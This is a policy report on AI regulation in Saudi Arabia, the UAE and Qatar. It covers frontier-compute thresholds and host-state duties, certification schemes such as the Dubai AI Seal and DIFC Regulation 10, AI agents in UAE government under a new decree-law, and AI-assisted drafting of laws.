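The UAE's computing power is already large enough to train a model that reaches California's threshold for a frontier model, 10²⁶ operations. The 35,000 GB300 chips that Washington approved for G42 could carry out that many operations in about six weeks. The first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE could power roughly 65,000 to 100,000 such chips, which could do it in two to three weeks if they were all used to train one model.

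The usual objection is that the developer already has these duties. OpenAI knows its models far better than an Emirati official would, has its own framework and has to follow California's law, so a second set of rules might add paperwork without making anyone safer.

The existing rules leave a gap in the security of model weights. OpenAI's framework lists security measures, but it ties for the lowest score among the twelve frameworks on defining how secure its weights must be at each level of danger. G42's framework has clearer aims but applies to G42's own models. Since July 2026, the American rule on chips for the UAE's approved companies has set no security conditions.

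A more serious objection is that an official given access to a tenant's weights for an inspection could copy them. In Abu Dhabi, the same man oversees AI and the intelligence services. A foreign developer would have good reason to refuse inspection. The safest duties for a host state are therefore those that do not require access to the model. The state could set a minimum standard for guards and staff checks, and require operators to report very large training runs. It could also ask tenants to confirm that they have tested their models, and ensure someone can shut a site down quickly.

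The UAE and Qatar took a small diplomatic step in this direction in November 2026, when they signed a declaration against the unauthorised transfer or misuse of sensitive AI technology (Combs, 2026, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*). Saudi Arabia was not among the ten signatories.

The case for placing duties on hosts is stronger than the case for heavy rules on Gulf developers, because the first large site is about to start. How far those duties should go depends on what the tenants run. If tenants only use finished models to answer users' questions, the host's main duty is to protect the model weights. If they train new frontier models there, the host also needs to know about dangerous test results before release. OpenAI and G42 could settle the question by publishing which kind of work the site will do.

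For the Gulf's own models, the most useful evidence would be an independent test of K2 Horizon's biological and cyber capabilities, in English and Arabic, after testers had trained away its refusals. If it performed clearly worse than a model that evaluators had already cleared, light rules would be enough. If the testers could not rule out that it could give serious help with a weapon, the UAE would need binding rules on releasing model weights, even if the model was far behind the leading ones.

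## Getting an AI system certified or approved

Most companies that sell or use AI in the Gulf adapt an existing model to a narrow job, such as screening job applicants or deciding who gets a loan, rather than build a frontier model. These uses usually require no permission or certification mark. The clearest exceptions are in finance, where the Dubai International Financial Centre (DIFC) requires a certificate for some high-risk systems, and Qatar's central bank must approve some of the systems that banks use. Most other schemes are voluntary, although in practice a company needs Dubai's AI Seal to get AI contracts from the emirate's government.

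### What a certificate covers

A certificate can cover a product, a management process, a company or a person. Buyers easily confuse these because the badges may look similar.

| Subject | Gulf example | Assessor | What it does not show |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI system | Regulation 10 certificate in the DIFC | A firm that the DIFC has accredited | That a later version still meets the requirements |
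| A management process | ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | A certification body | That any particular model is accurate or safe |
| A company | Dubai AI Seal | Dubai Centre for Artificial Intelligence | That the company's products work |
| A person | Saudi badges for AI engineers and data scientists | A scientific committee | That the person's employer follows good practice |

The UAE's National AI Test and Validation Lab also awards a mark to systems that pass its security tests. None of these schemes is a substitute for a frontier safety framework.

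### ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001 is a voluntary international standard, published in December 2023, for how an organisation manages AI. Senior managers adopt a policy and give named people responsibility for it. Staff assess the risks of each AI system and its effects on people, choose controls, and explain in a "statement of applicability" why they adopted or left out each control in the standard's annex. The organisation must also audit its own work and correct any problems it finds.

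An organisation that wants a certificate hires an outside certification body. Its auditors first read the organisation's documents and then check on site that staff follow them. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year.

An accreditation body checks the certifier. ISO/IEC 42006:2025 sets the requirements for bodies that certify AI management systems. NABCB, India's accreditation board, has turned these requirements into a checklist for certifiers that apply to it, the *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026). According to Ali's *GDRFA Dubai becomes first UAE entity to secure AI governance certification*, the British certifier BSI awarded a certificate to Dubai's government directorate for identity and foreigners' affairs under accreditation from the Dutch Accreditation Council. Certifiers without accreditation can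 also issue ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, so a buyer should check that a certificate names both the certifier and the accreditation body.

The DIFC got its own ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in November 2026 and announced that it was the first financial centre in the world to get one (Emirates 24|7's *DIFC becomes first financial centre to achieve ISO/IEC 42001:2023 for AI governance* (2026)). The certificate covers how the centre itself manages AI, not how the thousands of companies with offices there do, so a bank in the DIFC cannot use it as evidence about its own loan model.

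### Saudi self-assessment, badges and accreditation

SDAIA, the Saudi data and AI authority, offers an ethics self-assessment on its National Data Governance Platform. Government agencies, companies and independent developers can use it to measure how well they follow ethical AI principles, according to El Independiente (2024). The assessment is probably based on SDAIA's own principles, which include fairness, privacy and security (Baker McKenzie's *Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority reveals AI Ethics Principles 2.0*). It could help a small firm that has never listed its AI risks, but because applicants score themselves, a good score reflects only their own opinion.

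SDAIA awards graded badges to AI engineers and data scientists. Ajel reports that candidates go through a standard evaluation with three levels, and that an independent committee of researchers and other experts oversees the process. A badge may help an employer choose between candidates, but it is not evidence about the systems they build.

The Saudi accreditation certificate demands much more. SDAIA introduced it in 2026 under the Personal Data Protection Law, for organisations inside or outside the kingdom that control personal data or process it for others. Hashash (2026), in *SDAIA Introduces Accreditation Certificates For Controllers And Processors Under The PDPL*, describes the procedure:

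1. The applicant joins the National Register of Controllers, appoints a data protection officer and hires legal and technical staff with at least three years' experience.
2. It documents its security measures, its procedure for data breaches and its yearly staff training.
3. It chooses an assessor from SDAIA's list of licensed firms and discloses any complaints or past violations.
4. The assessor has up to 90 business days, or about 18 weeks, to evaluate the application and report.
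5. If the applicant passes, the assessor issues a certificate for two years, and SDAIA adds the organisation to a public list.

The assessor must revoke the certificate if the holder breaks the rules or gave false information. A merger or division of the company also voids it. The holder must apply for renewal at least 30 business days before the certificate expires. If the assessor can again take 90 business days, a company that waits until the deadline could be without a certificate for about 12 weeks.

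Strictly speaking, this is certification, and the licence SDAIA gives the assessor is closer to accreditation. The scheme covers data handling rather than AI, so a bank could protect every applicant's file and still use a model that turns away good borrowers.

SDAIA has also drafted a national AI risk management framework that covers finance, health care and education. The US International Trade Administration described it while it was open for public comment. The unified risk framework reported in September 2026 is probably the final version, but a company should check whether the text includes a penalty before treating it as binding.

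### The Dubai AI Seal

The Dubai Centre for Artificial Intelligence launched its seal in April 2025 for companies licensed in Dubai that sell AI or build it into their products. Applying is free. The company describes its activities, services, partnerships, and current and planned projects, and states how many AI specialists it employs, according to Dubai Media Office's *Dubai Finance Calls on Government Entities to Contract AI-Certified Suppliers*. The centre then checks that the company provides AI and issues a seal with a serial number, which customers can look up online.

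These criteria can exclude firms that are AI companies in name only, but they don't involve testing a product. According to the Dubai Centre for Artificial Intelligence's *Dubai AI Seal*, the seal's six tiers, from E up to S, reflect a company's contribution to Dubai's economy. A large company with a poorly made chatbot could therefore rank above a small one with an excellent medical system. Early members of the top tier included IBM and the Emirati telecoms company e&.

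By May 2025, 325 companies had applied for the Dubai AI Seal (Dubai Media Office's *‘Dubai AI Seal’ Sets Industry Standard for Trusted AI*), but the number of seals awarded may be much lower.

Reports disagree about whether the seal is compulsory. Gulf News covered the launch under the headline *‘AI Seal’ now mandatory for UAE, Dubai government partnerships* (Gokulan), but its later article *UAE goes AI* described the seal as not yet mandatory. In October 2025 Dubai's finance department "urged" government bodies to give AI service and consultancy contracts only to companies with the seal (The National, *Dubai Finance Department urges government agencies to use companies with AI seals*, 2025). In the same announcement, it told them to inform suppliers of the "requirement". As its legal basis, the department cited a 2020 law that requires suppliers to be licensed, registered and authorised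 to deliver what they sell, which is a more general condition than holding a seal.

A supplier should treat the seal as required for Dubai government AI contracts, since an official who ignores the instruction has to explain why. The seal is voluntary for private sales. The instruction came from Dubai's government, so it does not bind federal ministries or Abu Dhabi.

### Regulation 10 in Dubai's financial centre

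The DIFC is a financial free zone with its own courts and data protection law. Regulation 10 took effect there in September 2023, and full enforcement began in January 2026, according to *DIFC Regulation 10* (Malik, 2026), a guide from the compliance-software company Vanta.

The regulation covers systems that process personal data with some autonomy. The person who benefits from the system is its "deployer" and carries the main responsibility, even if someone else runs it. A company that runs it on the deployer's instructions is an "operator". A bank that deploys a system therefore can't shift the main responsibility to its software supplier when nobody fully controls what the model does with the data.

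DIFC's *Data Protection Regulations* (2023) and Waystone's *A Guide to AI Regulation in the DIFC* together give the following steps:

1. The company assesses the system's risks to people and enters it in a register, with its uses and the parties that receive the data.
2. It writes a plain notice that users see when they first use the system, explaining what the system does with their data and how it affects their rights.
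3. It builds in a trigger that makes the system ask for human help when its processing might be discriminatory, and keeps evidence of this for anyone affected who asks.
4. It decides whether the system does "high-risk processing".
5. If so, and if the use is commercial, it appoints an Autonomous Systems Officer and gets the system certified by a firm that the DIFC has accredited.

A company can first try out its system in the DIFC's "accelerator", a programme that tests systems against the regulation.

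The regulation sets four conditions for high-risk systems. The DIFC's data protection commissioner must have set certification requirements, the system must meet them, it must process data only for purposes that humans have defined or approved, and the company must have appointed the officer. Mayer Brown's *AI Regulation in the DIFC* (2026) joins these conditions with "or", but the official text uses "and", so appointing an officer is not enough on its own.

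The first condition matters because the regulation effectively bans high-risk systems until the commissioner sets requirements. Mayer Brown still expected further guidance in January 2026, while Waystone describes a certification framework as already published. The framework must have been at least partly in place by November 2025, because the DIFC had by then accredited an outside certifier, White Label Consultancy. It was the only one at the time, according to Pinsent Masons' *A closer look at Regulation 10 (including certification requirements)* (2025). By September 2026 there was at least one more, Middle East Privacy.

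Kennedys' *The Dubai International Financial Centre amends the Data Protection Law* reports that fines can reach $50,000 and that, since July 2025, people have been able to claim compensation for damage. That fine is modest for a bank, but a bank that wrongly refused thousands of applicants could owe much more in compensation. The commissioner can also investigate companies that make misleading claims about their certificates, a power that would be useful in every scheme described here.

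In the summer of 2026 the DIFC consulted on changes. According to Hadef & Partners, the draft would add safety, including protection from physical harm, to the design principles, and the officer would be expected to have more technical expertise than an ordinary data protection officer. A new Regulation 11 would let the commissioner recognise outside certificates, which could spare companies a second full assessment. Applicants should check whether the DIFC has enacted these changes.

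| Scheme | Assessor | Cost | Valid for | Penalty | Number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDAIA ethics self-assessment | The applicant | – | – | None known | – |
| Saudi accreditation certificate | Firm licensed by SDAIA | – | Two years | Revocation | Public list planned |
| Dubai AI Seal | Dubai Centre for Artificial Intelligence | Free | – | – | 325 applications by May 2025 |
| Regulation 10 certificate | Firm accredited by the DIFC | – | – | Fines and compensation | – |

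### Qatar's guidelines and its supposed AI law

Qatar has no national AI mark comparable to these. In February 2024 its National Cyber Security Agency published guidelines on using AI securely. They advise organisations to identify and reduce risks, including those of generative AI, and to let the people in charge of high-impact systems meaningfully oversee them. The guidelines are advisory, so nobody needs the agency's approval to use a chatbot.

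Banks face much stricter rules. The Qatar Central Bank issued its AI guideline on 4 September 2024 (QNA's *Qatar Central Bank Issues Artificial Intelligence Guideline* (2024)). Some accounts date it to April, but in May the bank's governor was still waiting for comments on a draft, according to Gulf Times' *QCB plans to issue first guidelines on how to adapt AI* (2024). Al-Khalifa (2024), in *AI Regulations in the Gulf Cooperation Council Member States*, a guest post for the US Library of Congress, summarises the main duties. A licensed firm must:

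- adopt an AI strategy and hold its board and senior managers accountable for what its systems decide
- keep a register of its AI systems and disclose to the central bank how it decides which are high-risk
- get approval before launching a new system as a provider, or materially changing an existing one
- get approval before it signs a contract to buy, license or outsource a high-risk system
- tell customers when they are dealing with AI, and get their explicit consent to the risks

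A firm that wants an exemption has to apply for one. Digital Policy Alert's *Implemented Artificial Intelligence Guideline on Regulating the use of Artificial Intelligence* describes the approval duty more narrowly, as applying to high-risk systems, so a bank with a low-risk system should ask the central bank before assuming it is exempt.

The word "guideline" is misleading for the Qatari central bank's rules. *Comparative analysis of AI regulation for fintech cybersecurity and privacy* describes Qatar's approach as non-binding and without enforcement, while Crowell & Moring's *The Middle East's Big Bet on Artificial Intelligence and Data Security* (2025) calls the central bank's rules mandatory. It is safer for a bank to treat them as mandatory, because the central bank licenses it and can penalise it for ignoring instructions. This reasoning does not extend to shops or hospitals, which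 the central bank does not regulate.

Qatar probably has no general AI law in force, although some websites claim it does. *Comparative analysis of AI regulation for fintech cybersecurity and privacy* (2026) recommends that Qatar make its rules for high-risk systems binding, which would be odd advice if a law already did so. Qatari laws carry a number and a year and appear in the Official Gazette, so only the gazette can settle the question. A company should ask anyone who cites the supposed law for its number and gazette issue before spending money on compliance.

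### Which instruments are binding

Data protection laws are the main binding rules on AI for ordinary companies, because most commercial AI systems handle information about people. The national enforcers are SDAIA in Saudi Arabia, the UAE Data Office in the UAE and the National Cyber Security Agency in Qatar. The DIFC, Abu Dhabi Global Market and the Qatar Financial Centre each have their own data law and regulator, so two offices in the same city can fall under different rules.

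Banks in the rest of the UAE also have guidance from their central bank. In February 2026, CBUAE (2026) announced a guidance note on consumer protection and the responsible use of AI by the financial institutions it licenses. Pinsent Masons explains that the central bank expects these institutions to keep an inventory of their models and to have a documented system of AI governance suited to their size. The note is guidance, but a bank's supervisors will probably ask about it. The Dubai Financial Services Authority supervises banks in the DIFC.

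| | Saudi Arabia | UAE | Qatar |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Binding** | Personal Data Protection Law (2021, amended 2023) | Federal data protection law (2021); in the DIFC, its Data Protection Law (2020) and Regulation 10 | Data protection law (No. 13 of 2016); central bank's AI guideline, for firms it licenses |
| **Required for government contracts** | – | Dubai AI Seal, for AI contracts with Dubai's government | – |
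| **Voluntary** | Ethics self-assessment, professional badges, accreditation certificate, generative AI guidelines | Central bank's guidance note, AI charter, national laboratory's mark | Cyber security agency's guidelines |

ISO/IEC 42001 is voluntary in all three states, though a customer can make it a condition of a contract. Vehicle permits and the UAE's new decree-law on AI in federal bodies are each separate systems. Emirates 24|7's *UAE issues federal decree-law regulating use of AI in government entities* (2026) reported the decree-law on 8 December.

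### One loan-scoring model in Riyadh, Dubai and Doha

Suppose a bank with licensed offices in Riyadh, the DIFC and Doha wants to buy a machine-learning model that scores applicants for personal loans. The model automatically approves applicants with high scores and rejects those with low scores, and a loan officer decides the rest.

In Riyadh the bank does not need any of SDAIA's certificates, but the data protection law applies. Its implementing regulation requires explicit consent for using credit data and for fully automated decisions, as well as an assessment of the effects on privacy. Serious breaches of the law can bring fines of up to 5 million riyals ($1.3 million). The bank could complete the ethics self-assessment and apply for the accreditation certificate, but neither would authorise the model. The bank should ask the Saudi Central Bank, which supervises lenders, whether the new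 model needs approval.

In the DIFC, the bank must first work out whether Regulation 10 applies. The regulation probably covers a machine-learning model, but it may not cover a simple scorecard that adds fixed points for income and subtracts them for debt, because its guidance excludes systems that humans fully determine.

The next decision is whether the model is high-risk. Malik lists credit scoring as an example. However, the certification rule in the 2023 text refers to only one part of the legal definition of high-risk processing, which covers new technology that materially increases the risks to people or makes their rights harder to exercise. A model whose refusals nobody can explain would probably qualify. The bank should assume it needs a certificate unless the commissioner confirms otherwise.

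According to Al-Khalifa, the Qatar Central Bank instead counts an AI system as high-risk if a failure could seriously harm the firm's own business or the wider financial system. This definition protects banks more than borrowers. A model that unfairly refused a few hundred small loans would hardly threaten a bank's operations, so the bank could class it as low-risk in Doha and high-risk in Dubai. If the bank does class a system as high-risk in Doha, it needs approval before signing the contract with the supplier.

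| | Riyadh | DIFC | Doha |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Permission** | No AI certificate; ask the Saudi Central Bank | Certificate if high-risk | Central bank approval if high-risk, and possibly otherwise |
| **Documents** | Privacy assessment, consent records | Risk assessment, register, user notice, evidence file | AI strategy, register, risk assessment, checks on the supplier, consent records |
| **Tests** | Fairness, under voluntary principles | Bias, and whatever the certifier requires | Those needed for the risk assessment |
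| **Human oversight** | Data protection officer | Automatic referral to a person; Autonomous Systems Officer | Meaningful oversight by staff; accountable board |
| **After an update** | Revise the privacy assessment | Ask the certifier | Approval for a material change |

These rules leave much of the bias test to the bank. Suppose the bank runs the model on the files of 1,000 citizens and 1,000 foreign residents who repaid earlier loans equally well, and the model approves 600 of the citizens but only 450 of the foreign residents. Regulation 10 requires the bank to assess the risk of treating equally good borrowers differently in this way and to have the system call in a person, but it does not say how large a gap is acceptable. The bank has to choose a limit, write down its reasons and be ready to defend them.

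The bank can reuse the model's technical description, the list of data the model uses, the supplier's security documents and much of the risk assessment. If the bank has an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, the policies and audit records behind that certificate will help in all three cities. A Saudi accreditation certificate may help the bank move data out of the kingdom, because the Saudi transfer rules recognise such certificates as a safeguard in some cases. The DIFC has joined an international system that certifies companies' data transfers, according to Dubai Media Office, but that system would not certify the loan model.

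The test results are much harder to reuse. A model trained mostly on data from Saudi citizens may be unreliable in Qatar, where most residents are foreigners and a borrower who loses a job may have to leave the country. The bank should therefore repeat the accuracy and bias tests on local applicants in each city. It also needs separate consent forms and approvals.

### How certification goes wrong

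Self-assessment is least reliable when the applicant has something to hide, and a company that has never checked its model for bias can honestly report that it knows of none. SDAIA could improve its ethics tool at low cost by auditing a random sample of answers, since even a small chance of inspection would give applicants a reason to answer carefully.

A seal awarded to a company is also easy to mistake for one awarded to a product. Baker McKenzie's *Dubai AI Seal identifying trusted AI providers* describes the seal as giving companies "a seal of approval regarding their AI solutions". Khalfan Belhoul, who heads the foundation behind the seal, said it helps to ensure that AI in government meets the highest standards of quality and security. Counting a company's AI staff and partnerships cannot show that its products meet those standards. A procurement official who reads these statements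 may skip product tests, which the seal was not designed to replace.

Even a good certificate becomes less reliable as the model is updated. If the bank retrains its loan model every three months, it will use eight versions during the two years of a Saudi accreditation certificate, which doesn't cover the model anyway. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor returns each year, but mainly to check that the bank follows its own update procedure. Qatar's central bank has the best rule for updates because it requires new approval for a material change, but the rule still relies on the bank to recognise a change as material. A supplier can also change a model that the bank rents over the internet without the bank noticing, so the contract should require advance notice and give the bank time to repeat its tests.

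The independence of the assessors is another concern. Middle East Privacy certifies systems under Regulation 10 and also supplies companies with outsourced Autonomous Systems Officers. Nothing suggests that it has done both for the same client, but if it did, it would be judging its own work. International rules forbid management-system certifiers to offer consultancy on such systems for this reason. The DIFC could apply a similar rule, but so few firms are accredited that it might then have trouble finding assessors. Demand is likely to grow, since the share of DIFC firms that use AI rose from 33% in 2024 to 52% in 2025 (*DFSA Advances Competitiveness with AI and New Regulations* (2026)).

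### Can light schemes be tightened?

Gulf officials can reasonably reply to these criticisms that their markets are small, and that a foreign supplier facing an expensive approval process in Qatar may not sell there. Local assessors are also scarce. Digital Watch's *Rapid AI growth tests regulation in the Gulf* describes governments under pressure to regulate quickly without harming their plans to diversify their economies. A free, simple scheme lets officials find out which companies use AI and what goes wrong before they write strict rules.

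Some of these schemes have become stricter. Qatar's central bank governor spoke in 2024 of starting with guidelines and perhaps adding a wider framework later. The DIFC began fully enforcing Regulation 10 more than two years after adopting it, and used the time in between to accredit certifiers.

The Dubai AI Seal is a less encouraging example. Within six months it went from a new voluntary mark to an expected condition of government AI contracts, but its published criteria still concerned the company's size, projects and partners. Once hundreds of companies depend on a mark for contracts, they have a reason to resist a tougher test.

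Dubai could keep the free seal as a register of genuine AI companies and add a product test only for systems that affect people's health, income or legal rights. *Comparative analysis of AI regulation for fintech cybersecurity and privacy* recommends a similar division for Qatar, with binding rules only for high-risk systems. Recognising good foreign certificates, as the DIFC has proposed, would reduce the cost. Each scheme could also publish how many applicants it refused and certificates it withdrew, to give buyers some idea of how hard its mark is to get.

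## Using AI inside government

The UAE has the most ambitious plan of the three states for AI in government. It wants AI agents to run half of federal services and operations by about April 2028. An agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out a series of steps, such as checking a form, searching a database and issuing a permit, without waiting for a person at each step. A federal decree-law reported on 8 December 2026 legally permits ministries to use agents. Saudi Arabia relies mainly on guidelines from SDAIA, its data and AI authority, and Qatar on advice from its cyber security agency.

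### How a ministry adopts an agent

Maryam Al Hammadi, secretary-general of the UAE Cabinet, has used the example of an agent that handles applications for trade licences and issues them, Al Bayan reported in November 2026. A ministry that wanted one would have to:

1. Classify the data. A list of registered companies may be public, but an applicant's passport is not.
2. Decide where the agent will run and who can get into that system.
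3. Buy the agent, or build it on a platform that the government shares.
4. Assess what could go wrong, before launch and while the agent is in use.
5. Name an official who answers for its decisions.
6. Monitor the results and give applicants a way to complain.

Of the three countries, Saudi Arabia has the most detailed written advice on officials' use of generative AI. In January 2024 SDAIA published guidelines for government bodies that cover government data and critical decisions, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Published SDAIA Generative Artificial Intelligence Guidelines for Optimal Adoption in Government Entities*. The guidelines include mandatory rules on putting government data into these tools, common scenarios and a checklist, according to DataGuidance. The advice is useful because an official who pastes someone's application into a public chatbot may send personal data abroad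 before the ministry has signed any contract.

Abu Dhabi has an agreement with Microsoft and G42's cloud company Core42 for a "sovereign" cloud, meaning one that keeps government data under local control. It should be able to process more than 11 million digital interactions a day, according to the UAE Government's *AI enabled digital transformation via PPPP*. Microsoft still has to obey American courts, so local control is not complete. A Saudi agency has to deal with several authorities. CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia* lists separate ones for government data, cloud computing and cyber security. The National Cybersecurity Authority's *AI Cybersecurity Guidelines* (2026) are meant to ensure that AI systems meet cyber security requirements.

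UAE federal bodies can build their agents on FedAI, the shared platform that the Cabinet approved in November. Seventeen partners have joined the programme, according to The National's *Sheikh Hamdan oversees expansion of government AI ecosystem as 17 partners join* (2026). A shared platform is easier to secure than many separate ones, but a fault in it could affect every ministry at once. In practice, suppliers to Dubai's government need the emirate's AI Seal.

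SDAIA's 2026 risk framework should help Saudi agencies with the fourth step. Gowling WLG describes it as a national "guide" to finding, assessing, treating and monitoring AI risks, which suggests it carries no penalty of its own.

All three states want a person to remain responsible. SDAIA's ethics principles require organisations that adopt AI to nominate people for specific ethics roles, according to Morrison Foerster. By September 2024, when SDAIA launched its AI Adoption Framework, a guide for public and private organisations, 23 Saudi government bodies had set up AI offices, Ajel reported. Dubai appointed 22 chief AI officers in 2024 and issued an AI policy for its government bodies in 2025. Every Abu Dhabi government body has a chief data and AI officer responsible for both adoption and governance, according to the Department of Government Enablement, which runs the emirate's digital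 services. The post combines promotion and supervision, as Saudi Arabia's SDAIA does at the national level.

Qatar's guidelines also ask for human oversight of high-impact systems.

### What the UAE's decree-law lets a machine decide

Many laws give a power to a named minister or authority, so a ministry that handed the decision to software could face a legal challenge. The decree-law solves this by letting all federal bodies use AI to exercise their powers and take decisions without separate amendments to each law, according to Al Bayan. It also applies to contractors that do government work, but not to private companies' own use of AI.

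AI may not exercise an authority's discretion. In the licence example, an agent could check that the applicant has paid the fee and that nobody else has registered the company's name. If the law lets an official waive a requirement for a good reason, the official must decide whether to waive it, but AI may analyse the case and recommend a decision.

That distinction is clear on paper, but heavy workloads could make it less clear in practice. An official who received 400 recommendations in an eight-hour day would have 72 seconds for each and would probably accept nearly all of them. The decree-law requires human oversight in proportion to the risk and to the system's independence. The review time this requires will depend on general rules that the Cabinet has yet to issue, as Al Amir (2026) explains in *UAE issues landmark law regulating AI use in federal entities*.

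The decree-law's largest gap is its scope. It excludes systems that only generate content, analyse information or make suggestions, and that cannot choose a course of action or carry it out with other tools. A program that scores visa applicants and leaves a clerk to click "refuse" could therefore fall outside the law, and the applicant would lack the protection that applies when an AI agent issues the refusal.

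Where the decree-law does apply, a federal body must tell a person if AI played a substantial part in preparing a decision that affects their legal position. Secrecy and security can limit this duty. People keep any existing legal right to object or appeal, but the decree-law does not seem to create a new one. Al Bayan's summary mentions no penalty for a ministry that breaks the rules.

| | Saudi Arabia | UAE | Qatar |
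|---|---|---|---|
| **Main texts** | SDAIA's generative AI guidelines and adoption framework (2024), risk framework (2026) | Federal decree-law (2026); Dubai's policy for its own bodies (2025) | Cyber security agency's guidelines (2024) |
| **Legal force** | Guidance, alongside binding data rules | The decree-law binds federal bodies | Advisory |
| **Who is responsible** | People in named ethics roles | The authority that holds the legal power | Those in charge of high-impact systems |
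| **Must tell people about AI's role** | No general duty known | Yes, within limits | No general duty known |

### Half of the federal government in two years

Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid, the UAE's prime minister, announced the 50% target in April 2026. He described agents capable of "autonomous execution and decision-making" and said the government would assess ministers on how well and how fast they adopted these agents (Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*). Three months earlier, Al Hammadi told the World Economic Forum in Davos that "responsibility and authority must always remain firmly human" (UAE Cabinet's *Maryam Al Hammadi* (2026)). The decree-law reconciles the two statements by allowing automatic decisions while leaving discretion and legal responsibility with officials.

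The UAE's rollout has been quick. The first agents, launched in May, work in areas such as procurement and taxation (Emirates 24|7, *UAE launches AI assistants for government services, says Mohammed bin Rashid*, 2026). In June, 50 federal bodies began 90-day sprints to build their own, Middle East AI News reported. The Cabinet has also approved training for 80,000 federal employees, according to the Dubai Media Office. Mira, the personal assistant for government services, should be available from March 2027 (Saseendran, *UAE launches mira, AI assistant for government services; available from March 2027*, 2026).

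The target is hard to verify because the government has not explained how it will measure progress. Suppose a ministry offers 100 services, and the 50 simplest account for 10% of its staff's work. If it automated those 50, it would reach 50% by number of services but only 10% by work. A ministry under pressure to show results will prefer to count services.

The Ministry of Cabinet Affairs and the Presidential Court have raised their own targets for AI agent deployment to 75% and offer staff prizes for effective agents, according to Middle East AI News' *UAE government bodies target 75% AI agent deployment*. Mohammad Al Gergawi, who heads the ministry, also chairs the taskforce in charge of the federal project, so he will help to judge his own ministry's performance.

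### Abu Dhabi's AED 13 billion, and its neighbours

Abu Dhabi wants to be the world's first "AI-native" government by 2027. Its strategy for 2025 to 2027 has a budget of AED 13 billion ($3.5 billion) for more than 200 AI tools, full automation of government processes and a move to the sovereign cloud. The Department of Government Enablement (2026) projects that the strategy will add AED 24 billion to GDP and create 5,000 jobs.

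Its first-year results are impressive, if accurate. TAMM, the emirate's app for public services, has 3.8 million users and offers more than 1,150 services. The department claims that AI resolves 95% of requests, that 92.5% of users are satisfied and that 95% of public employees have completed AI training.

These figures are hard to reconcile. The department credits TAMM with eliminating over 36 million visits a year, or almost nine for each of the emirate's 4.1 million residents. That is plausible only if it counts most online transactions as avoided visits. It also reports 1.9 million cases completed through conversational AI. If those were the 95% of requests that AI resolved, there would have been only about 2 million requests, far fewer than the visits avoided. The department is probably counting different things, but without definitions an outsider cannot tell how much of the improvement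 came from AI and how much from ordinary online forms.

Saudi Arabia's best-known government platforms are Absher, the interior ministry's app for documents and permits, and Tawakkalna, which SDAIA launched during the Covid-19 pandemic and later expanded into a general government app. Both are mainly digital services, so a large number of users is weak evidence of the quality of any AI in them. In 2020 SDAIA said that its data analysis had identified more than $10 billion of possible government savings and revenue, but it gave no audited total of money actually saved.

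Qatar buys more of its government AI from abroad. In February 2025 it signed a five-year agreement with the American company Scale AI for more than 50 uses of AI in public services by 2029. Ghanem's *‘No longer a future concept’* reports that the Qatari official Reem Al Mansoori has also described a multibillion-riyal programme of AI and smart projects. That programme may be connected to the 9 billion riyals ($2.5 billion) of technology incentives that Qatar's prime minister announced in 2024. Neither announcement included measured results.

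### Writing laws with AI

On 14 April 2025 the UAE Cabinet approved a plan to draft and revise laws with AI and created a Regulatory Intelligence Office to run it. The system is still in development. Al Hammadi said in November 2026 that the government hoped to give federal and local bodies, legislators and legal specialists access to it in 2027.

The system is supposed to work in a cycle:

1. It links laws to court judgments, government services and public opinion, so that officials can see how each law works in practice.
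2. It follows changes abroad and looks for gaps, conflicts and repetition in Emirati law.
3. It proposes a draft, which specialists review.
4. It simulates the draft's effects on the economy and society.
5. Human legislators approve the law and issue it.
6. The system follows enforcement and results, and suggests amendments.

A government white paper calls the model behind this a "unified regulatory digital twin", a live digital copy of the country's laws and how they operate. It would include the financial free zones, which have their own commercial law, according to Pinsent Masons' *UAE explores AI-assisted law making and ‘dynamic’ regulatory regime*. If the government wanted to raise the retirement age, for example, the twin could list every pension, labour and visa rule that mentions the current age, including any that a human team might miss.

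This is a sensible use of AI. The Cabinet's secretariat justified the project by pointing to the growing number of regulations and the overlaps between them, according to UAE Legislation's *The General Secretariat of the Cabinet introduces its New Regulatory Intelligence Ecosystem* (2025). Finding a contradiction between two laws is also a fairly safe task, because a lawyer can check the result by reading both.

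The government's headline target, however, is to cut the time it takes to issue a law by up to 70%. Middle East AI News presents this cut as already achieved in trials in early 2025, but Al Hammadi still called it a target in November 2026.

Making laws this quickly could leave less time to check them. Suppose a law takes ten months, four for research and drafting and six for consultation, review and approval. Even if AI did the research and drafting instantly, the process would be only 40% shorter. For a 70% reduction, the government would also have to cut the other six months to three. The white paper's principles put clear and coherent legislation ahead of "faster law", so officials may have to choose between that principle and the target.

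Legal experts also warn that AI may misinterpret legal texts (Digital Watch's *AI to draft and amend UAE laws*). The Arabic text of an Emirati law is the authoritative version, and a small change of wording can turn a power into a duty. To address this risk, the white paper proposes "Sovereign Governance-in-the-Loop", a framework under which people decide at every critical point, according to UAE Legislation's *UAE Government launches at World Economic Forum in Davos its 1st Whitepaper* (2026). Marie Chowdhry of Pinsent Masons expects this to involve audit trails and a way to shut the system off, but that is her inference.

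Nearly all the people who check the drafts work for the government that wants the law. The Federal National Council, the UAE's parliament, has 40 members. The rulers appoint half of them and select the electoral college that chooses the rest. The council can advise on laws but not block them. The white paper's other contributors were PwC, which calls itself the project's strategic partner, and Presight, a G42 company. Both companies know the system well, but neither is impartial about it.

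The government has not published an error rate for the drafts or a list of the mistakes that reviewers caught. It could measure the error rate cheaply by giving the system 100 old laws as they stood before an amendment and asking it for a new draft of each. Independent lawyers, without knowing which version came from AI, would compare each draft with the amendment that the government passed and count wrong references, missed conflicts and unintended changes of meaning.

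Errors would matter more if the government also enforced laws automatically. The secretariat's 2025 plan included monitoring and "immediately enforcing" laws through direct links to government databases. At present, an official who notices an absurd rule can pause and ask a superior, but automatic enforcement could apply it to thousands of people before anyone noticed.

### Police cameras and phone apps

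Police in all three states use AI to watch public places. Abu Dhabi launched a citywide camera system called Falcon Eye in 2016, and Dubai's police began a facial-recognition programme, Oyoon, in 2018. Saudi authorities use AI to count and direct crowds during the Hajj pilgrimage, where crushes have killed thousands of people. For the 2022 World Cup, Qatar linked about 15,000 cameras, some with facial recognition, to a central command room.

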